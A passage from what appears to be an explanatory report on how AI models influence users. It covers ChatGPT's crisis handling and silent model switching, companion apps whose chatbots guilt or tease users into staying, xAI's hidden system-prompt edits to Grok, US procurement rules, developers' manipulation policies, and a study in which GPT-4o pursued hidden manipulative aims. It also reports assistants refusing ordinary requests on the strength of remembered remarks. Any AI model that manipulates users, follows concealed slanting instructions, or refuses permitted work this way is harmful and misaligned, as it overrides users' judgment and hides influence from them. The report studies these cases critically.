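| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer calculates that about 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.2 million were in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group.

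OpenAI defined what counted as a bad answer, and language models graded the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The clinicians are a better check, though OpenAI recruited them through its own network, and some members of that network also wrote ideal answers for the company. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins.

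The clinicians found smaller improvements than the other columns show, even though they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o, rather than the August 2025 version of GPT-5. This is possibly because they judged deliberately difficult conversations. Their figures are the more cautious guide to how ChatGPT responds when a conversation goes badly.

Later updates haven't always been safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users tried to draw out harmful replies over long conversations. The share of replies that broke the company's rules on self-harm tripled, from 3.3% for the June 2026 model to 9.9% for the August model that replaced it. OpenAI released the August model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad answers in experiments with real users.

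The company had also trusted results from real users over a warning sign when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. This time it at least counted harmful answers instead of thumbs-up ratings, but dangerous conversations are so rare that a live experiment could easily miss a change. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 began replacing these models in ordinary chats on 7 October, so the August scores don't describe the model most people now use.

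### Claude's crisis banner

Claude's main crisis measure is a banner with links to human support. It appears when Anthropic's classifier, a small model that scans conversations, detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The banner can also offer a short plan for staying safe. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* explains to users why they might see it.

The banner also appears when someone discusses fiction about suicide, as Anthropic explains in its protocol. A novelist may find this irritating but can see what has happened and continue the conversation.

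Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic offers it to adults. Claude kept showing crisis resources even when testers pushed back or changed the subject. It was worse at judging whether to give information, listen or refer someone for help. Common Sense Media advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

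### Complaints about switched models

ChatGPT's model switching caused more anger. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system could switch models for individual messages within a chat and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder points out that users would not otherwise know which model was active, and that the stated trigger had expanded from "acute distress" to any sensitive or emotional topic.

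Many paying subscribers complained that OpenAI was moving them away from the model they had chosen, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In a post on the company's forum, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, one user described a deep emotional bond with GPT-4o and said it was deceptive to keep showing that name on the screen after the switch. In another post, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user found the replacement more limited and asked for a way to opt out.

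The Decoder also reports complaints from neurodivergent people and people under stress, who had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and said it responded overcautiously to neutral statements. These people chose to post, so their complaints can't show how often ChatGPT misjudged someone.

Misjudgments would probably be common, however. OpenAI estimates that 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning in a week. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people at risk and about 1,000 who are not. Nearly nine in ten of the people flagged would have reason to feel misjudged. OpenAI could reduce these mistakes by flagging fewer people, but it would then miss more of those in danger.

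An assistant's memory can cause similar trouble even without a safety system. Yang collected public reports of assistants that used earlier conversations against the user. One assistant refused an unrelated technical request because the user had once mentioned sleeping badly. Another declined to write one more image prompt and accused the user of procrastinating. A person might accept such a remark from a friend, but these users had only asked for help with a task.

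### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

On a companion app, the chatbot plays a friend or romantic partner. Most such apps earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so the company gains when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

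Emotional manipulation appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that the number was much larger than the team had expected. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, had none, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

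The study doesn't show who chose these replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, so a possessive farewell there might come from another user's description of a jealous boyfriend. It might also come from the model's training or the company's instructions. But in each case the company gains from the extra time users spend chatting, and it can test for such replies as easily as the researchers did.

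To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
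|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Begging and restraint annoyed people enough that an app using them might lose customers. The hint, which exploits the fear of missing out, kept people longest. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit, so competition between apps is unlikely to get rid of it.

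Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to write back to the pushier messages. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In 75.4% of 250 conversations where people had replied to a manipulative message, they said again that they wanted to leave, and many were replying only to be polite.

The delays were short, and participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The experiment also can't show how guilt affects someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. Guilt might work much better on that person, since De Freitas found earlier that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot.

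### Five examples and four questions

The table applies the four questions for judging influence to five examples, including an invented one in which someone adds a hidden instruction to make users calmer about hospital closures.

| Example | Whose aim? | Does the user know? | Through reasons? | Easy to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible break reminder | Mainly the user's | Yes | Partly; it states a fact, but also interrupts | Yes, with one tap |
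| Unannounced switch of model | The user's safety, and probably the developer's reputation | Only if they notice or ask | No | No |
| Encouragement to see a doctor | The user's | Yes | Yes, if the assistant explains why | Yes |
| Guilt-laden farewell | The company's | They see the plea but may not think of the company's interest | No | Yes, though many feel they should reply |
| Hidden instruction about hospital closures | That of whoever wrote it | No | No | No |

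Encouragement to see a doctor meets every criterion, provided the advice is sound. The break reminder nearly does. A pop-up offers little argument for taking a break, but the user can see it and dismiss it.

The farewell is harder to classify because the user can read every word of it and close the app. It is still manipulative, because it uses a person's good manners or affection to override a decision they have just announced, so being easy to refuse isn't enough to make influence acceptable.

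The last two questions have the same answers for the switch of model and the political instruction, and the question about knowledge has nearly the same answer. Only their aims clearly differ, and people easily misjudge their own aims. Whoever wrote the instruction about hospitals might sincerely want to stop angry people from abusing nurses. But calmer users might also be less likely to protest against a closure that will cause deaths. Anger is sometimes a reasonable response to the facts, and a hidden instruction prevents users from judging for themselves when it is.

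### Can a good purpose justify hidden influence?

People who judge influence by its results can defend switching a user in crisis to a different model without telling them. Some model has to answer, and no model is neutral, just as every layout of Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria affects what people eat. If one model is safer for a person in crisis, using another for the sake of openness could lead to that person's death.

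Announcing the switch might also do harm. A man may believe at three in the morning that his neighbours are putting thoughts into his head. If he then sees a notice that the system has detected signs of delusion and replaced the model, he could take it as more proof. If the quieter reply helps him sleep and he sees a doctor the next day, it is hard to say what he lost by not being told.

Klenk argues that well-meant influence can still use manipulative means, and that it remains ethically problematic if it bypasses a person's reasoning or consent. On this view, the man has lost the chance to object to a stranger's judgment about his mind, even if the judgment was correct. Klenk also warns that relying on persuasive systems may weaken people's ability to judge for themselves. Someone whose assistant always soothes them gets little practice at working out whether they have a reason to be upset.

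Klenk writes that people can feel real grief when an update changes a chatbot they are attached to, a problem that also bears on the switch. The GPT-4o user who complained of losing a trusted companion may be the kind of person the system was meant to protect, and the protection hurt because the user was attached to the chatbot.

The two sides disagree most sharply when hidden influence helps someone who never finds out about it. People who care only about results see nothing wrong, while those who believe people have a right to make up their own minds consider the secrecy itself wrong. On the second view, an emergency might still outweigh that wrong, as it does when doctors treat an unconscious patient.

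The argument from results is weaker in practice because it depends on the company having judged the user correctly and measured the outcome. A person who doesn't know about the switch can't report that it was a mistake. OpenAI received complaints only because some users noticed. So even a developer that cares only about results has a reason to tell people, at least afterwards.

### Would it still work if the user knew?

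One proposed test for such cases is whether the influence would still work if the user knew about it. Advice to see a doctor would, because the reasons for it remain good after the assistant explains its aim. A break reminder already works even though the user can see its aim. The instruction about hospitals would probably be less effective if the assistant first said that somebody wanted the user to calm down.

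But the test fails for the slanted autocomplete in the Cornell experiments. The autocomplete steered people by offering one-sided suggestions, yet it would pass because warning them didn't weaken its effect. The hint in the companion apps might also pass, because a user who knows it is meant to keep them from leaving may still want to hear the "one more thing".

An influence can still work after people are told about it because its reasons are good, or because it exploits a weakness that people can't overcome just by knowing about it. The test doesn't distinguish between the two. It may also reject a defensible influence, since the unannounced switch might stop helping the man with delusions if he knew about it, though nobody has tested this.

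A better test seems to be whether people would agree to the influence if someone explained it at a calm moment. Trusted Contact works this way, because users choose the person in advance and can remove them at any time. OpenAI could handle switching similarly by describing it when someone opens an account, offering a setting to turn it off, and marking the affected replies later if a notice at the time might do harm. Whoever wrote the instruction about hospitals could not ask permission without revealing its aim, and no emergency would excuse the secrecy.

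Advance consent has a drawback too, because some of the people most at risk will never open the settings and others will turn the protection off. If OpenAI made switching the default, the protection would reach more of them, but many would have agreed only in the sense that they never changed the setting.

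## Grok's changed instructions and the US government's rules for the AI it buys

The instruction about hospital closures was hypothetical, but in 2025 people at Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, several real political instructions. Grok replies to public posts on X, Musk's social network, so outsiders could watch its answers change. That same year, the US government began using its buying power to influence how AI models handle politics.

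### February 2025: sources that Grok had to ignore

In February an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line after users on X found it and pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that the employee had acted without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee came from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". His quoted posts don't give the date the employee added the line.

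He did not promise new checks in those posts, and argued that the quick discovery showed the value of keeping prompts open. But The Decoder (2025) reports that the prompt also told Grok not to display the prompt itself. Babuschkin said this was to keep it from appearing in answers by accident.

The line changed which sources Grok could use, so a user who checked every source in an answer would have found nothing wrong. It did not change how the underlying model described Musk. When Nolan tested Grok for her article, it answered that he "amplifies disinformation".

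### May 2025: South Africa in answers about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For a few hours, Grok raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them, then brought up attacks on white farmers. According to WDEZ, South Africa's government says there is no evidence of persecution and calls the genocide claims unfounded.

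xAI said that the edit was unauthorised, bypassed its normal review and told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff responsible. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. It also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online.

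People noticed this instruction because it was clumsy. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked relevant, and the instruction might have lasted much longer.

### July 2025: "politically incorrect" answers and praise for Hitler

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt. One was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes another, which was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, followed by "No need to repeat this to the user."

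Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025). It also agreed with a user who suggested that a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films, and it named Jewish executives. Before the update, it had criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI paused its replies that evening. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation. An update the night before had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. After testing the instructions, xAI's staff blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The other two told it to match the tone and context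 of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Those two lines contain no political opinion, but they led Grok to echo any extremism already in a thread. xAI apologised, removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

That explanation can't account for the replies about Hollywood, which came during the weekend before the update went live at 11 p.m. on 7 July. The new lines in Grok's published instructions are the obvious possible cause, although MS NOW cautions that chatbot answers vary too much to trace a particular reply to a particular instruction.

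In another case, Grok's owner, Elon Musk, clearly directed the change. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

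### What a published prompt reveals

A published prompt lets outsiders read its instructions and compare the date of a change with changes in the answers. Without it, critics of the July update could only have guessed why Grok's answers had begun to express distrust of the media. But most users never look at GitHub, so they would not have seen the instruction about the media even though it was public.

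The file may also be incomplete. The old instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts were added by a separate piece of code, so checking the published prompt might not have revealed them.

Even a complete prompt doesn't show what a model learned in training. *The New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, its answers had moved right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy, but left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Readers could not have predicted this pattern from a line in the prompt about political incorrectness. Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative, 2025).

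Users found that Grok 4, released that month, searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions, even in new chats where nobody had mentioned him. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that testers suspected either post-training or hidden instructions. xAI then appears to have stopped the behaviour by revising the published prompt, but the public file does not show what caused it.

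Testing can fill some of these gaps. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the *Times* also examined a business version it called "Unprompted Grok". If the public product answers differently from the unprompted model, something added after training is probably responsible. A tester can add the published prompt to the unprompted model. If the answers still don't match the product's, the company may be using instructions or search settings that it hasn't published. The tester has to ask each question many times, and the method works only if the company sells access to the unprompted model.

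Responsibility for Grok's answers has since become harder to trace. Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI, and in March 2026 X stopped free users from asking Grok questions in posts (Futurism, *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*). In October, Musk said that a product called Grok Bot would use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Anthropic's training would then influence some answers given under the Grok name, while Musk's company could still add instructions. Anyone reading the prompt to find out who shaped an answer would also need to know which model wrote it.

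### How the US order defines neutrality

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after the Hitler posts, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting accuracy and objectivity first and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's examples of such manipulation include an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and America's founders.

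The neutrality principle also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That ban doesn't cover a slant that emerges unintentionally from training data or raters' preferences. And because suppliers can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, a supplier could argue that a published slant complies. Grok's July instructions might have passed on that ground, though its false answers would still have breached the truth-seeking principle.

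The White House budget office (OMB) later issued detailed guidance. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Agencies don't have to apply it to national security systems, but OMB encourages them to do so where practicable.

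The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, then wrote its own clause, which FedScoop summarises in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with contract templates that its branches can adapt. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) and MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describe the templates.

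| Document | What suppliers must do or show | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Offer models developed under both principles | After time to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Provide a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and tests, user guides and a way to report bad answers | The agency can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation |
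| GSA clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; report changes that materially increase bias within seven days | The government can suspend use at any time; after termination, the supplier's removal costs are capped at 25% of the order |
| Pentagon templates, October 2026 | Document compliance with both principles | The supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice |

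Under the OMB memo, agencies can also ask for system prompts, details of post-training, and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, but they should avoid demanding the model's weights. The memo sets no passing score for the bias tests and no baseline for neutrality.

The deadlines are long compared with the Grok incidents. The July update was live for only 16 hours, so it would have ended before a supplier had to report it. The right to suspend a model immediately would help more, but only if someone in government noticed the problem. Another GSA rule seems well suited to Grok 4's searches for its owner's views. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a model that searches or reasons in steps must show users a summary of the steps it records. Under that rule, an official could have seen that Grok 4 had searched for Musk's posts.

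### How the government has applied its rules

GSA revised its neutrality requirement several times. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March 2026 draft asked suppliers to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance, while the June draft required them to ensure it. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, objected that the standards were vague and that nobody can guarantee perfect accuracy because models produce probable answers. The final clause dropped the ban on partisan judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" on accuracy instead.

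Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). But the executive order still applies, and the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause's critics find unclear.

Grok's case suggests that enforcement has been selective. Hickok (2026) reports in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that civil society groups, including her own, told OMB that buying Grok violated the order. They cited, among other things, Grok's answers on South Africa and the Holocaust. As of March 2026, the government had kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform that more than 3 million people can access. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents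 per agency, and under the memo, agencies are to amend existing contracts only where practicable.

Hickok also objects that suppliers test their own models and that complaints go to the supplier. The first objection is weaker now that GSA has reserved the right to run its own tests. The second is partly wrong, because the memo also requires agencies to set up a way for their staff to report violations. Members of the public who receive a slanted answer from a government chatbot are not guaranteed a way to report it.

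The administration treated Anthropic much more harshly, but in a different dispute. After the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, Trump called it "radical left" and "woke" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). GSA ended its agreement with Anthropic, as ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw it as a security threat. The neutrality rules weren't the stated reason, but other suppliers could see that a political label might lose them government business.

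### Should a government set the terms?

Public bodies have good reason to refuse AI tools with a hidden slant, because officials use them to research and draft policy, and citizens who disagree with the slant still pay for the tools and live with the results. There is some evidence that models lean left. In a *Washington Post* test described by 商傳媒, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, both sides 47% of the time and never only the right-leaning side. Such results depend on which issues the testers choose and what they count as left-leaning. They don't show that anyone intended the lean, but they are a reason to test models before buying them.

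But the government, as the buyer, then decides what counts as neutral. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports tests for bias but fears that "ideological content" could become a label for whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause still leaves some room for political pressure, though less than the drafts did. An election can also reverse the definition. Brookings contrasts Trump's order with one by Joe Biden, which warned that AI could intensify existing inequalities, a concern that Trump dismissed as "toxic" ideology.

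A supplier that retrains its model to pass government tests might also sell that version to everyone, because maintaining two is expensive. Writing a special system prompt only for federal users would leave the public version unchanged. Trump seems to want the wider effect. At the signing he urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Changing the model for everyone would also affect foreign governments that use it. A former senior figure in Britain's AI programme told Dunn of a struggle between the engineers who build models, the owners and the politicians.

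GSA requires suppliers to disclose whether they have modified a model to meet a foreign government's requests or rules, but no equivalent clause makes them tell the public what they changed to satisfy the US government. Extending the disclosure rule to changes made for any government, including the US, would address part of the objection without anyone having to agree on what neutrality means.

### Chinese limits and models that anyone can retrain

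China directs its models' views much more openly. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. These rules apply to every such service, whereas an American company can give up federal contracts and keep selling its model to everyone else, though this is harder for a company that depends on government business.

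State limits are harder to maintain once a developer lets people download a model. A deployer can train the model further on examples of the answers it wants and run the result on its own machines. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity used this method on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and released a version that answered questions the original had avoided. A deployer could also use it to add a slant, and the original developer could neither see nor stop the change.

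The American rules distinguish fully open models, which come with their training code and data, from open-weight models, which come only with their weights, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA exempts only fully open models from some requirements on foreign control, which makes sense because weights alone don't reveal what the developer rewarded in training. But the original training data can't show what a deployer changed later. The OMB memo's optional questions to resellers about their own prompts, filters and retraining are more useful for that. Outsiders can also compare the deployer's version with the original, which anyone can still download, by asking both the same questions.

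## Developers' own rules on manipulation, and tests of whether they hold

The American procurement rules cover only the AI that federal agencies buy. For everyone else, developers largely write their own rules about what an assistant may do to its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules on manipulation. The rules differ in what they cover, and each company can change its own.

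### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) listed "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the company's aims. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the latest revision, on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to make their own choices.

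Several of OpenAI's promises bear directly on influence:

- It will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. OpenAI (2025) calls this a red line and applies it to every deployment of its models.
- It will never use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity intentionally.
- It intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

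The last two appear in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reported that the red lines did not change in October.

OpenAI's promise about system messages rules out making the kind of edit to ChatGPT that an xAI employee made to Grok. The promise doesn't cover other companies' products. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow its ChatGPT commitments but doesn't require them to.

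The document's ranking of instructions also gives deployers more freedom. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, but objectivity is only a default, which a user or deployer can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. That is true when the user gives the instruction, but a deployer gives it in a system prompt, which the user seldom sees.

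In the pension example, the provider could tell the model to argue for its managed fund, and that would override the default. An instruction to exploit anxious customers' fears should still cross the red line. Many instructions fall between these two, and the model has to judge each one. OpenAI trusts deployers on the grounds that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers to competitors, but customers won't leave because of a slant they don't notice.

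The October revision also covers answers slanted by what ChatGPT remembers about the user. In an example that Mowshowitz quotes, a user who once called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on government agencies. The good answer gives both supporters' and critics' views, while the bad one adopts the Democratic view without saying so. Days after OpenAI published this example, the Princeton team found in its first audit that memory moved ChatGPT's election answers slightly towards the user's party.

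OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. The company usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of the models' behavior, so a slanted answer may show only that training hasn't caught up. But OpenAI can keep its promise about system messages from the day it makes it.

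### Anthropic's constitution and Google DeepMind's threshold

Anthropic calls its equivalent of the Model Spec a constitution. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with Claude's character. Under the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant.

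Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test is stricter than asking whether the influence would still work if the user knew about it. The slanted autocomplete in the Cornell experiments kept working after a warning, but an honest assistant would hardly be comfortable disclosing an instruction to favour one side in every suggestion.

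The constitution also lets deployers restrict what Claude does but not turn it against the users it is talking to, for instance by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. Claude may consider the legal, financial or reputational harm that its behaviour could cause Anthropic, but it should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight. For example, it should help a journalist with a critical story about Anthropic just as it would with one about another company.

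An outsider can test that rule by asking for the same story about Anthropic and about a rival, then comparing the drafts. The exception for reputational harm makes the result harder to judge, because Anthropic could cite it to defend some caution in the draft about itself.

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. In September 2025 it added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. The company then reviews its safeguards before releasing the model.

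The stealth chatbot shifted opinions by one percentage point in eight weeks. A chatbot with that effect would presumably fall far below this threshold, even with hundreds of millions of users. The threshold also concerns what a model could do, whoever uses it, and doesn't limit how Google itself may tilt Gemini's answers.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a similar threshold. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI graded each model's risk in all four areas and would not release a model that still scored above a set level after safeguards.

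In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The revised framework focused on severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

This is defensible because persuasion seldom does sudden, irreversible damage, and in experiments most of its effect on opinions faded within months. But the Model Spec sets no test score that would block a release. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update that same month, despite having written rules against sycophancy. A persuasion test might not have caught that update either, but the episode shows the risk of relying on a written rule that no release test enforces.

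### Who can change the rules

| Document | Who can change it | Are changes public? | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI; any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve it | Yes, in a log on GitHub | Some promises cover OpenAI's own conduct, but the document gives no outsider the power to enforce them |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic | Anthropic publishes the text | Mostly it guides Claude, which may refuse seriously unethical requests even from Anthropic |
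| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | The company publishes new versions | It sets steps for the company, which judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | The company publishes new versions | It sets conditions for release, which the company applies itself |

A public log of changes lets outsiders notice when a company weakens a rule. Mowshowitz found, for example, that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling a model's side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to one that users can override. But the log covers only the Model Spec, which describes the model, not the whole product. OpenAI could change how ChatGPT's memory works, and so change its answers, without editing the Model Spec.

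None of these documents specifies how large an effect on users would count as manipulation. Jenkins and colleagues argue that without explicit limits on what an AI agent may do, organisations can't measure whether it complies. Outside testers therefore have to choose their own measure, usually how much people's beliefs change.

### Everyday advice with a hidden aim

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested assistants that gave ordinary advice while pursuing an aim the user didn't know about. Each of 1,035 adults in the US and UK picked a question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then exchanged messages with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds and rated the statement again.

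The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the assistant:

| Aim | Used the person's profile | Kept its advice general |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden and harmful, such as making the user dependent on AI | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| Hidden and benevolent, such as encouraging healthy ways to cope | Version 2 | Version 4 |
| None; balanced pros and cons | Version 5 | Version 6 |

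The profile included the person's job, personality and values. Assistants with a hidden aim could also use a tactic from a changing list that included guilt, flattery and claims of scarcity.

GPT-4o followed these instructions. Human raters who read a sample of the conversations scored its pursuit of the hidden aim at 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.4 for the versions without a hidden aim. A company's written ban on manipulation therefore doesn't ensure that its model will refuse to manipulate. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and newer ones may resist such instructions better.

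Participants' ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but that average counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to the neutral assistants, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. Much of the movement cancelled out. The effect size Shen and colleagues report, 0.148 SD, works out to a net change of about 3 points across all six groups.

Their comparison between groups is more informative. The odds of a person moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the assistant had a harmful aim. If 30% of people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46%. The researchers measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

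### Predicting belief change from a transcript

An auditor who has transcripts but can't survey the users would want to estimate the effect from the text alone. Shen and colleagues first tried four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasive language. Most of the scores had no clear relation to how far people's beliefs had moved. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

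They then gave each conversation and the person's first rating to four language models and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the person's profile made little difference for most models.

The predictions are less useful than these correlations suggest. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, missed the true rating by 14.3 points on average. Assuming that nobody would change their mind would have given an average error of 15.7 points, and two of the other models did slightly worse than that when they had only the conversation. Such predictions might help an auditor choose which conversations to examine, but they can't replace asking people what they believe.

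### An interface that points out manipulation

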